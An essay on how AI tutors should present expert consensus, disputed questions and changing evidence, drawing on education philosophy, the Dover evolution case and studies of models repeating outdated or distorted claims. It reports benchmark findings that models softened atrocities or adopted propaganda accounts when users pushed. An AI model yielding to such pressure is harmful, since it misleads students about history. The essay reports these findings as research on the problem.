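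When one model teaches many classes, its mistakes also reach all of them at once. Suppose that 1,000 teachers each have a 10% chance, independently, of misjudging a question. About 100 of them will get it wrong, and their pupils may later learn the right answer from someone else. If one model with the same 10% chance teaches all 1,000 classes, there is a 10% chance that every class gets the wrong answer. The average number of misled classes is the same, but when the model is wrong, no teacher in another classroom is giving a different answer. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features by March 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), and xAI has agreed with El Salvador's government to bring Grok to more than a million schoolchildren.

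An update can introduce an error for every user as quickly as it can correct one. In February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI later reversed the change and called it unauthorised, according to The Decoder. A tutor that reports expert opinion is open to the same interference, but anyone can compare its figures with the survey they came from. If a tutor's own estimate shifts from one month to the next, outsiders have much less to check it against.

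### The consensus first, then the estimate

Supporters can reply that the tutor can state the consensus first and then add its own estimate, labelled as such. On Monte Verde, it might say that most archaeologists think people reached the Americas before Clovis, that a 2026 study disputes the site's age, and that it thinks the study's critics have the better case. The student can then tell the archaeologists' view from the tutor's, which is based on reading their papers rather than examining the sediment.

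This answers most of the objection that a student can't tell an insight from a mistake, because she no longer has to take the tutor's estimate for established knowledge. But the estimate comes last and sounds like the verdict, so she may remember it and forget the rest. A bare label such as "in my view" also gives her nothing to check, so the tutor should say what its estimate relies on, how far off it could be and what would change it. Where experts overwhelmingly agree, the tutor should leave out a contrary estimate, since the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than they are.

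The minimum wage suits this approach better than most topics, because economists are divided and the published estimates are numbers that a student can compare. The median published estimate implies that if a higher minimum raises low-paid workers' wages by 10%, their employment falls by about 1.3%. The more pessimistic estimate for California's fast-food workers implies a fall of about 5%, if Dube is right about how much their wages rose. A tutor that judged the evidence itself might therefore answer:

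> Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. In a large survey in 2020–21, about two-thirds accepted that it raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers, many of them only under certain conditions. I think modest increases eliminate few jobs, but I could be wrong. If low-paid workers' wages go up by 10%, I'd expect their employment to fall by about 1%, though anything from almost nothing to 5% is plausible. I base this mainly on the typical result in studies of past American increases. Some economists think the methods behind the lowest estimates are faulty, and if they are right, my figure is too small. I'm much less sure about large increases, because there have been fewer of them and researchers disagree about the effects of California's. My estimate is only about employment, not about whether the minimum wage should go up.

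## The view that a tutor should teach the dispute and leave the verdict to the student

Some educators think the main aim of teaching is to help students learn to weigh reasons for themselves. A tutor with this aim would set out the positions on a disputed question and the evidence for each, but withhold its own verdict. For example, it would have students work on the minimum wage question themselves, using real studies.

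One argument for this view is that verdicts go out of date. A student who memorised in 1990 that the Clovis people were the first people in the Americas had learned something that archaeologists soon abandoned. If she had learned how archaeologists date a site, she could follow the argument about Monte Verde today.

Another argument, a political one, is that citizens have to decide questions on which their neighbours disagree, and school is a good place to practise. Lynn (2015), reviewing Diana Hess's 2009 book *Controversy in the Classroom* under the same title, repeats a finding Hess cites, that students who had discussed current issues in class were more interested in politics and knew more about it. This is only a correlation, and schools whose students already care about politics probably hold more discussions. A chatbot also can't fully replace a class discussion, because it can state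 an opposing view but isn't a classmate who believes it.

### Hess's advice to teachers

In her 2009 book, Hess calls it "irresponsible" for teachers to present everything as open, because deciding which questions are open is part of their job. She also says teachers should make these decisions and their grounds public. A company could do the same for its tutor by publishing which questions it treats as open and why, and outsiders could then challenge those decisions.

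She told Kappan that teachers should plan discussions, because most students don't know enough to take part in a spontaneous one. She used to want students to arrive with an opinion, but stopped because people find it hard to back down from a position they took in public. A conversation with a chatbot is usually spontaneous, so a tutor that opens with "What do you think?" is mostly asking for a guess. It would do better to give the student two or three findings first.

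A teacher can also lead students to an answer while claiming to leave it to them. *Engaging controversy in the classroom* describes Joel Kushner, who asked his class whether the American military should use torture in interrogations, and later realised that his choice of readings had steered them towards "no". Hess and her co-author Paula McAvoy thought he was wrong to steer them after presenting the question as open.

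Small signals can have the same effect. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, gives the examples of saying "that's right" to one student and raising an eyebrow at another. If a chatbot answers "Great point!" when a student argues that minimum wages cost jobs, and "Have you considered the other side?" when she argues that they don't, it has more or less told her what to think.

The evidence that teachers need to hide their views is mixed. Hess and McAvoy, in *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, found no sign that classes moved towards their teacher's politics, and about 77% of students didn't expect to adopt a view because their teacher shared it. The other 23% were more likely to come from poorer families and to know little about politics. Students also felt more responsible for taking part when the teacher stayed neutral. These results are about human teachers and rely heavily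 on students' self-reports. Still, students usually ask a tutor about things they don't know well, which is a reason for the tutor to be careful with its own opinions.

### Two tests of an open question

Philosophers of education call teaching "directive" when the teacher wants students to accept a particular answer, and "nondirective" when she doesn't. To choose between them, she needs a way to tell which questions are open. The simplest test, whether anyone disagrees, counts far too many questions as open. Tes' *How should we handle controversy in the classroom?* (2021) describes William Latson, a Florida headteacher who lost his post in 2019 after telling a parent that he would stay neutral on whether the Holocaust happened.

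In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed what philosophers now call the epistemic test, under which a question is open if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) quotes the passage in which he defines "reason" as the knowledge and standards of evidence available at the time. Whether a question is open can therefore change. Dearden's example was the far side of the Moon, which people could only speculate about until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959.

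Michael Hand defended this test in a 2008 paper. He argued that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, students will conclude that agreement, rather than evidence, justifies a belief. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith replied that a maths teacher can withhold an answer without suggesting that there isn't one. Tillson accepts their reply but defends the test on other grounds. He argues that some facts, such as that smoking causes cancer, are so important that a teacher wrongs a student by letting her leave with a false belief about them. This argument is strong for questions about vaccines and alcohol but weak for questions about the first Americans.

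According to Aldridge's summary in *Reading Task* (2026), Hand argued in 2007 that the state shouldn't force anyone to eat well, but a school can still encourage healthy eating, because giving pupils good reasons isn't coercion. He was answering an argument similar to the claim that a tutor should stay neutral on diet because what people eat is their own business.

Hess and McAvoy prefer a political test for political issues. Under this test, an issue is open if it is actively debated in public life, for example in elections, courts, party platforms or legislatures. They want students to be ready for the debates they will face as voters.

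The two tests give different answers to several of the questions below.

| Question | Epistemic test | Political test |
|---|---|---|
| Are humans warming the climate? | Settled | Open in the United States |
| What should governments do about it? | Open | Open |
| Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Open | Open |
| Should Britain have a minimum wage at all? | Open | Settled |
| How far was Germany to blame for the First World War? | Open | Not a political issue now |

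American politicians still dispute whether humans are causing climate change, although climate scientists don't. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 2025 to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, it argued in part that the science was less certain than the agency had once judged. If teachers applied the political test to facts, they would have to present the cause of warming as an open question.

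Hess and McAvoy avoid this result by treating empirical questions separately and telling teachers to rely on climate scientists for those. According to *Engaging controversy in the classroom*, they object that opening a settled factual question asks students to take seriously evidence known to be false. So their position on factual questions is close to the epistemic test.

Hand (2025), in *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?*, asks whether teachers should stay neutral on a question that the evidence settles but that still divides a democracy. A tutor has little reason to stay neutral, because it can tell a student that politicians disagree about the cause of global warming without suggesting that climate scientists do.

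On the minimum wage, the tests give the same result in the United States, where economists are divided and candidates campaign on the issue. They give different results in Britain, where no major party now wants to abolish the national minimum wage. The Conservative Party opposed it when Labour introduced it in 1999, but later accepted it and raised it sharply in 2016. An economist can still reasonably argue that topping up low wages from taxes would help poor families more, so a tutor using only the political test would leave out a good question.

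The First World War also shows that a question can stay open among researchers after politicians lose interest. Germany's responsibility for the war was a fierce political issue in the 1920s because the Treaty of Versailles tied it to reparations. No election depends on it now, but historians still argue about Fritz Fischer's 1961 case that Germany's leaders were chiefly responsible. Christopher Clark spread the blame much more widely in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), and a student can learn a lot by weighing the two. Hess and McAvoy could fairly answer that their test is for choosing political issues and doesn't stop a history teacher from covering this question.

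According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson separates disputes among experts alone from disputes between experts and the public. The dispute over Germany's share of the blame belongs in the first group. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* puts global warming and evolution in the second.

### Evolution and the Dover case

The main objection to teaching the dispute is that a two-sided lesson can make students think researchers disagree when they don't. In the early 2000s the Discovery Institute, a Seattle organisation that promotes intelligent design, urged American schools to "teach the controversy" over evolution. Intelligent design is the belief that some features of living things are the work of an unnamed designer. The slogan sounds like the view in this section, because teachers would present both sides and let students decide.

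Biologists agreed about evolution, though a list of dissenters could make them seem divided. In 2001 the institute published the names of about 100 scientists who doubted Darwin's theory, and the list later passed 1,000. The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, replied with a list of scientists who accept it, but allowed only people named Steve or something similar to sign. That list also passed 1,000, although only about 1% of Americans have such a name. A student who doesn't know how many scientists there are could mistake a thousand dissenters for a large minority.

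In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to make students aware of intelligent design and of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory, according to the court's opinion in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005). Education Next's *A Setback in Dover* reports that biology teachers were to read 14- and 15-year-olds a statement that evolution was a theory, "not a fact", and refer them to a book on intelligent design. The teachers refused, so administrators read it, and eleven parents sued.

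Judge John Jones ruled in December 2005 that intelligent design was not science and that the Dover school board's policy broke the constitutional ban on establishing religion. He called the tactic of teaching the controversy "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard". He also criticised the assumption that any problem for evolution counts as support for design. A gap in one theory isn't evidence for another, but students can easily think it is when a lesson offers them only two choices. A tutor that presents every question as a choice between two positions encourages the same mistake.

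Jones objected to public schools teaching intelligent design as an alternative to evolution in science lessons. Education Week (2006) reports that he did not object to people studying and debating it. Because he relied on the ban on establishing religion, his ruling wouldn't stop a school from presenting a false dispute unrelated to religion, such as one about vaccines.

The National Center for Science Education (NCSE) notes that the decision shifted the emphasis of the movement against evolution. A 2008 Louisiana law, for example, encourages critical thinking and open discussion of scientific theories, including evolution and global warming, without mentioning intelligent design. A developer could accidentally create the same problem by instructing a tutor to give both sides of every question.

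Supporters of the epistemic test reply that it excludes creationism, because nobody can defend it by the standards of modern biology. They can also still teach through inquiry. Hand, in *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020), thinks presenting a settled moral standard as open is "tantamount to deception", but points out that students can still investigate a settled question if the answer takes work to find. A tutor could ask a student why fossils and DNA give similar family trees, without pretending that biologists doubt evolution.

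The wording of the question also matters. Tillson argues that a teacher who asks "Do vaccines cause autism?" raises a doubt that experts no longer have. A tutor shouldn't introduce that question as a debate, but should answer it if a student asks.

### Questions that are still moving

Tipping questions are the hardest for teachers, because the decision to call one open or settled is itself part of the dispute. Some teachers Hess and McAvoy studied wanted to treat same-sex marriage as settled because they thought opposing it was no better than racism. Bertucio observes that opponents of same-sex marriage saw declaring the question closed as just another attack. Whichever a teacher chose, some parents would think she had taken a side.

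Questions of fact usually cause less anger, but the epistemic test can still be hard to apply to them. Dearden saw that serious people could disagree about whether a question was controversial at all. He asked whether a vote or a panel of experts could decide, and offered no solution. Bertucio thinks that on moral questions the test ends up following whatever most educators believe, though he finds this less of a problem in science. Even in science, one archaeologist in 2026 could reasonably think that the new study had reopened the date of Monte Verde, and another could think that its samples came from the wrong layers.

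Tillson proposes waiting until the relevant experts agree before teaching an answer as true. He accepts that someone may know the answer earlier, as Darwin arguably did when other biologists were still divided. Relying on expert agreement makes the test usable, but it also means the tutor will share the experts' delays in accepting a correct answer.

Agreement is also not enough if the state punishes dissenters, as the Soviet state did in Lysenko's time. Sokal notes in *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"* (2026) that Soviet biology departments then rarely invited geneticists to speak, just as today's departments rarely invite creationists. The difference is that biologists accepted evolution after two centuries of open debate.

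The test also has only two answers, while expert opinion changes by degrees. Economists' agreement that minimum wages reduce employment declined over decades, and the question did not become open in any particular year. A teacher planning a single lesson may still have to call a question either settled or open. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) warns that teachers in moral education may mistake a controversial standard for an uncontroversial one, and she makes the same error if she calls a question settled too early.

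A tutor can avoid the choice by telling the student how experts are divided. If it tells her this at the start, she may just side with the majority, so on most disputed questions it could let her work through the evidence first. If researchers have settled a question that may affect her health, the tutor should tell her the answer at once.

A student may not be able to reach the verdict herself. In *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, Gregory argues that teachers should guide students' inquiry without trying to persuade them. Tillson objects that students often lack the knowledge to judge, and that if a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the physics was probably too hard for them. A student can't settle the minimum wage debate in twenty minutes either, but she can learn what economists disagree about and what evidence would help to resolve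 it.

### A lesson on the minimum wage

Suppose a student asks her tutor whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. The tutor could begin with California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, which both sides have studied. Starting with the supply-and-demand diagram or Card and Krueger's New Jersey study would present one side's case first.

"Two teams have looked at this," the tutor might say. "One found that fast-food jobs fell by about 3.5% over two years, and the other found a fall of about 1% or less. How could they get different answers from the same data?" The student guesses that someone made a mistake. "Maybe," the tutor replies, "but suppose fast-food jobs in California fell by 2%. How many of those losses did the higher wage cause?"

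She starts to say all of them, then wonders whether some restaurants would have closed anyway. "Nobody can see what California would have been like without the increase, so researchers compare it with other states," says the tutor. "Suppose jobs grew by 1% in one state and fell by 1% in another." She works out that the higher wage seems to have reduced jobs by 3% if she uses the first state and by 1% if she uses the second. The tutor tells her that the real teams also use different comparisons, and that the second team's estimate shrinks when it matches California more closely to the other states.

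The tutor then asks what result ought to change each team's mind. The student says the team with the small estimate should worry if jobs had fallen a lot whichever comparison states it used. She can't think of anything for the other team, so the tutor suggests looking at the years before the increase. "If California was already losing fast-food jobs compared with those states," she says, "then the wage didn't cause all of it." The tutor agrees that some of the 3.5% would then come from an older trend.

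"So who's right?" she asks. "I'll leave that to you," says the tutor, "but I can tell you what economists think about minimum wages in general." It gives her the results of the 2020–21 survey, in which economists split into three similar-sized groups. It then asks what she would want to know before joining one. She says she would start with California's job figures from before April 2024.

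## Whether AI models repeat outdated consensus

A model that repeats an old consensus would mislead the tutor under all four views. A tutor that gives each position the weight experts give it would describe a division of opinion that no longer exists. One that follows official guidance might quote a withdrawn edition, and one that judges the evidence itself would begin from a view that newer studies have weakened. A tutor that teaches the dispute might spend a lesson on a question researchers have settled, or miss one they have reopened.

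Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where Cochrane and professional bodies date each version of their conclusions, so testers can compare versions. Outside medicine, there is little beyond a study of AI output about Neanderthals and a test, covered in a later section, that uses polls of economists from before and after models' training cutoffs.

### Why old findings have a head start

A new finding first appears in a few journal articles. Over the following years, other researchers cite it, and journalists, textbook writers and students repeat it. If researchers later reject the finding, most of this writing stays online.

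Suppose people write the same number of pages about a question every year, and researchers change their minds three years before a model's training cutoff, after twenty years of agreement. Even if every writer switches to the new answer at once, the pages from 20 of the 23 years, or 87% of the total, give the old answer. If the web grows so that the number of new pages doubles every three years, about half of all the pages still give the old answer.

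Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (*Facts Fade Fast*, 2025) looked for this pattern in the training data of OLMo 2, one of the few models whose developers publish all of it. They searched about 3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) for the titles of Cochrane reviews and counted the matches by the year each review came out. The average count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. The counts include pages that mention a review to criticise it, so they measure attention rather than agreement. They still show that a review published well before the training cutoff can have far fewer mentions in the training data than an older one.

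### Medical conclusions that changed

Vladika and colleagues also tested what models had learned. They found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them. In 2011, for example, reviewers said they needed better studies to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little. The researchers asked eight models to answer each of the 512 questions with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", without giving them any documents to read.

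The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because picking one of the three labels at random would give the outdated verdict a third of the time. Polzak and colleagues also found that models tend to give definite answers, and Cochrane's most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer, so a model with this tendency would often match the newest verdict without having learned of it.

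The full set of 16,501 questions is more informative. The five models' average score was lower for every review year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The researchers put the models' cutoffs at 2023, so missing data could explain poor scores on the newest questions but not on those from 2017 to 2022. Recent reviews may be harder for other reasons, such as covering more obscure treatments, but the decline is what one would expect if older findings have had longer to spread.

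In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used invented wrong answers to distinguish recall of outdated advice from guessing. Each of their 721 questions is about advice that a medical organisation later revised. The model can choose the current advice, the superseded advice, either of two plausible answers that neither version of the guideline gave, or "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the superseded advice 15.1% and an invented answer 2.9%. If it had been guessing, it would have chosen the invented answers about twice as often as the superseded advice. It chose them about a fifth as often, so many of its mistakes were probably memories of old advice.

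Accuracy also fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at any model's cutoff. An advertised recent cutoff is therefore weaker evidence that a model knows current guidelines than schools might think.

The models were less accurate about older guidelines than current ones, which suggests they were not simply stuck in the past. When Guan and colleagues asked what an older version of a guideline had said, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were for the current version. The researchers also asked whether a piece of advice was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 placed the change at about the right time in fewer than 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers fluctuated irregularly from year to year. An AI tutor working from memory may therefore give mostly current advice but still misinform students about how expert opinion has changed.

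### Neanderthals

Archaeologists don't publish their consensus in numbered editions, so testers have to estimate indirectly how old an answer is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to generate 200 descriptions of a day in the life of a Neanderthal, and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time, to make 400 pictures. They then used software to convert the descriptions, the pictures and 2,063 scholarly abstracts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looked for the years whose abstracts were most similar to the AI output.

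The AI-generated text about Neanderthals was closest to scholarship from the early 1960s, while the pictures were closest to work from the late 1980s and early 1990s. The most typical pictures combined errors from different periods. They showed stooped, hairy figures like those in early twentieth-century drawings, and some also included metal, glass or thatched roofs, which Neanderthals never had.

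Magnani and Clindaniel suspect that copyright is partly responsible. They could download only 378 of the articles in full, and most of those dated from 1927 or earlier and were therefore out of copyright in the United States. If AI developers face the same restrictions, their training data will lean towards old scholarship too. But OpenAI has not published the training data for either model, so this explanation is a guess.

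The date in the 1960s is also rough. Of the descriptions GPT-3.5 wrote from the plain prompt, 82% didn't fit any of the themes the researchers had found in the most relevant abstracts, so even the closest match was not very close. A short story about gathering berries may resemble old abstracts partly because it is vague. The prompts also asked for a scene rather than an account of what archaeologists think. Both models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with current ones, so it is best treated as a record of how older models behaved.

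### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers not to rely on it, so there is much less doubt about what a model ought to say. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models with no internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention, and asked whether each paper had been retracted. Every retraction came at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs, but the models still said that 82% to 88% of the papers had not been retracted.

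The wording may have contributed to this. Many answers explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were searching the text they were given instead of using what they had learned. But when they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were usually partly or completely wrong.

The models rarely claimed that an article had been retracted when it hadn't. When they read full articles from eight journals, they made this mistake only 55 times, against nearly 49,000 correct answers. They also couldn't have found the bad papers by reading closely, because when Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the methods, they reported some in most of the articles they assessed.

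A tutor without internet access is therefore much more likely to pass on a discredited finding than to reject a sound one as retracted. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes an example in which the small model OLMo-3-7B confidently repeats a claim that researchers have since withdrawn or disproved. This is one of the easier problems to fix, because journals normally post a notice on the retracted paper's page, which a tutor with a search tool can check.

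### What looking things up can fix

Retrieval also helps with changed conclusions, but less reliably. For each of the 512 questions, Vladika and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and gave five models the abstract of the first result. The models' scores rose by 3 to 16 points out of 100, but the best score was still only 42. The first result may not be the latest review, or a review at all.

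Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two more sophisticated research tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 percentage points, while the other lowered it by about 3. In one failure they examined, the model found the right guideline along with other web pages that appeared to conflict with it, and gave the wrong answer. A tutor that searches for "does the minimum wage cost jobs" will have the same problem, since the results can include both old study guides and new papers.

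In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could update medical recommendations without having to search for the evidence. For each of 1,709 changes to recommendations in clinical guidelines, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, then asked for an updated recommendation.

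The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9%. An answer could fall short by, for example, leaving out an age limit or making the new advice sound firmer than it was. An incomplete answer could still be correct as far as it went, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers agreed with the new guideline in what they did say. Another AI model, GPT-5, did most of the marking. Two doctors checked 300 answers and found a larger gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers to be clinically wrong.

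The researchers studied the errors of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It wrongly kept old content in 10.7% of cases where the guideline had changed only the strength or certainty of its advice. The rate was similar when the new guideline applied the advice to more or fewer people, but only 3.0% when it added something entirely new. Stronger models may not share this pattern.

If AI models repeat outdated consensus, that is a problem for tutors because expert opinion often shifts in small qualifications that are easy to miss. For example, some economists now expect job losses only from large increases in the minimum wage. To update the older claim that minimum wage increases reduce employment, a tutor has to keep most of the sentence and add the word "large".

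Better instructions help only a little. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence ahead of conflicting old advice, the share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share that fully incorporated the change barely rose, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

Even a model that interpreted its sources perfectly would be limited by how current they are. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found that 64.3% of 8,477 Cochrane reviews had never been updated. Among those that had been, the median gap between versions was nearly five years. Reviews are also months old when published. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between the last search for studies and publication in a sample of 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011.

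An old review can still be right, particularly if nobody has run a new trial. But in fields where researchers publish a lot, reviews may stay current for a median of just under three years, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*. A tutor can easily tell the student when the reviewers last searched for studies, so she knows how old the conclusion is.

### How many answers would be out of date

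The harm from a delay depends on how quickly answers change. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared the Cochrane reviews available in 1998 with the same reviews in 2002. Cochrane had updated 254 of them and changed the conclusions of 23, or 9%. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) found changed conclusions in only 8 of 204 reviews, or about 4%, among those from 2010 that Cochrane had updated by mid-2017.

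Guidelines seem to go out of date faster. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites a finding that about 20% of recommendations were out of date within three years. Vladika's team found a new verdict on a third of repeatedly reviewed questions, but some of those questions had gone through as many as nine versions over two decades.

If a share r of answers changes each year, a tutor that is n years behind will be out of date on 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ of them. If 4% change each year, a three-year lag leaves 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, out of date, and a ten-year lag leaves 33.5%. The table also shows results for the rates found in the 2005 study of Cochrane reviews and in the research on guidelines.

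| Answers that change each year | Out of date after 3 years | Out of date after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (9% in four years, as in Cochrane reviews) | 6.8% | 21.0% |
| 4% (illustration) | 11.5% | 33.5% |
| 7.2% (20% in three years, as in guidelines) | 20.0% | 52.5% |

The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same and no answer changes back. It also gives every question equal weight, although students probably ask more often about those in the news, where opinion is more likely to be shifting.

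The lag in the formula can be longer than the time since the model's training cutoff. A tutor whose cutoff was six months ago can be several years behind on a question if most of its training text on that question is old. Nobody outside the company that trained the model, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how large the lag is for a particular topic.

When scholarly opinion shifts gradually, an out-of-date tutor gives the wrong percentage but doesn't reverse the answer. Outright agreement that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell by 33 percentage points in about thirty years, or roughly 1.1 points a year. A tutor three years behind would overstate agreement by about 3 points on average, which hardly matters, and one ten years behind would overstate it by about 11. On Reconstruction, even a ten-year lag would make little difference to a short answer.

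### The opposite mistake

New studies usually don't change a review's conclusion. In the sample that French and colleagues examined, reviewers had new studies to add in 137 cases and kept their old conclusion in 114 of them, or 83%. This is a reason for developers not to address outdated answers by telling the tutor to trust the newest study.

Updating a research review too often can mislead readers in two ways. Researchers tend to publish positive results sooner than negative ones, so the first few published trials of a treatment can make it look better than it is. Repeated testing also makes false positives more likely. If a drug does nothing, reviewers who test the combined results once at the usual 5% level have a 5% chance of finding an effect. If they instead test the accumulated data after each of five equal batches, the chance that at least one test finds an effect is about 14%, as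 Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969.

Models may be especially prone to this mistake, since Igoe and colleagues found that they overreact to new results. The same tutor could therefore be years out of date when it answers from memory and too quick to change its answer when it searches. Vladika and colleagues suggest ranking the documents a model retrieves by both date and quality. Ranking by date alone would have put the March 2026 paper on Monte Verde ahead of nearly everything else archaeologists have written about the first Americans.

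A tutor can still mention an important new study right away, alongside the consensus it challenges. It should change its description of the consensus only when there is evidence that researchers have changed their minds, such as a new review or several independent teams accepting the study's conclusion.

### Whether models could slow the change itself

AI tutors can lag behind a shifting consensus, and some researchers think AI models could also slow the shift, because models are trained on text written by people who learn from models. For example, a student might learn an outdated view from her tutor and repeat it on a revision website, and developers may then use that text to train the next model.

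Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this loop mathematically. N − 1 people share one AI model, and each person also makes their own imperfect observations of some quantity. The model gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's answer a weight of λ₂. People treat the model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they told it, so they count their own observations twice. The model then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone. The group settles on a wrong answer if

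(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the left side is exactly 1. If trust in either direction is slightly higher, the group grows more and more confident in a false value, even though its members' observations are still right on average.

The result depends on people not realising where the model's answer came from, and in this version they never talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues accept that people probably give each individual less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against the loop. Economists who study the minimum wage read each other's papers and analyse new data, so they have ways to break out of the loop.

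The researchers looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. After new versions came out, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to fall faster. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. The researchers call this early-stage evidence. It concerns the range of ideas users raised, not whether those users held on to outdated ones.

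The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar proposed a different mechanism in 2026. People who work out a problem for themselves often add to public knowledge, for example by posting the solution online. If AI agents solve the problem for them, each person may be better off today while the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, points to a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, but argues that the collapse the economists describe is not inevitable. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that people who rely on AI become more alike and so produce fewer of the unusual ideas that later generations build on. If people post fewer corrections online, models will have less text from which to learn that a view has changed.

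AI shows little sign yet of narrowing the range of topics researchers study. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In computer science, it had already been falling for years. It seemed to fall faster in biomedical research after 2022, but most of that decline came from standard passages, such as licence statements, that more journals now include.

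Two researchers can choose the same topic and disagree about it, so a steady variety of topics doesn't prove that opinions are as varied as before. Bekkerman and colleagues also didn't cover economics or history. Still, a consensus shifts when researchers change their minds, and there is no good evidence so far that AI models have made them slower to do so. The loop seems more likely to affect students and the general public, who depend more on what a model tells them.

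## Whether AI models overstate fringe views or hide real disputes

A tutor with current information can still misjudge how far experts agree. It might treat a fringe view as more credible than researchers do, or present an active dispute as settled. Developers can cause one error while correcting the other, because an instruction to present both sides suits questions about the minimum wage but misleads students about evolution.

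### Distorted history

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested models on HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 events, mostly from the twentieth century. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account from mainstream scholarship and a distorted account that a government or political movement has promoted. In the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, for example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Soviet Union and contaminated nearby villages. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

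The researchers turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a direct question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a set of debate arguments. Five small or medium-sized models replied, and three AI judges decided by majority whether each reply was closer to the factual account. Depending on the model, between 10.6% and 31.6% of replies failed this test when the requests were neutral, and between 80.7% and 96.9% failed when the user pushed for the distorted version.

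The judges then graded the failed replies from 1 to 4. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini, which failed on 11.5% of neutral requests.

| Grade | What the reply does | Share of failed replies | Approximate share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the distorted account as true | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | Leaves out or softens the worst facts | 54.5% | 6.3% |
| 3 | Treats the two accounts as equally valid | 28.5% | 3.3% |
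| 4 | Admits the main facts, with hedging or small errors | 16.2% | 1.9% |

False balance appeared in only about 3% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies to neutral requests. Even that figure includes some replies to the debate request, which asked for arguments on both sides, because a reply that gave them without saying which account was correct also received a score of 3. Softening was more common. For instance, a reply might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict", and a student who didn't know the history would have no reason to suspect an omission.

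The models did worst on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and best on fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters. A tutor's explanation is probably most like a textbook chapter, so its failure rate may be below the average. Failure rates also varied by country, with replies about events in Guinea failing 38% of the time, compared with 11% for Germany. The researchers suggest that models have fewer good English-language sources on some countries.

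No professional historian helped build the dataset, and it has some inconsistencies. One entry gives 1960 as the date of Guinea's cultural revolution in its title but 1968 in its factual account. The AI judges also differed in strictness, with one failing 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral replies and another failing 28%. Their majority verdict matched that of five human raters on 86% of a sample of only 30 replies.

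Ortu and colleagues also told the judges to fail replies that understated an atrocity but not those that gave too high a death toll. This makes sense in a test for denial, but a model that stated one disputed death toll as certain would pass. The test therefore can't detect when a model hides real disagreements among historians.

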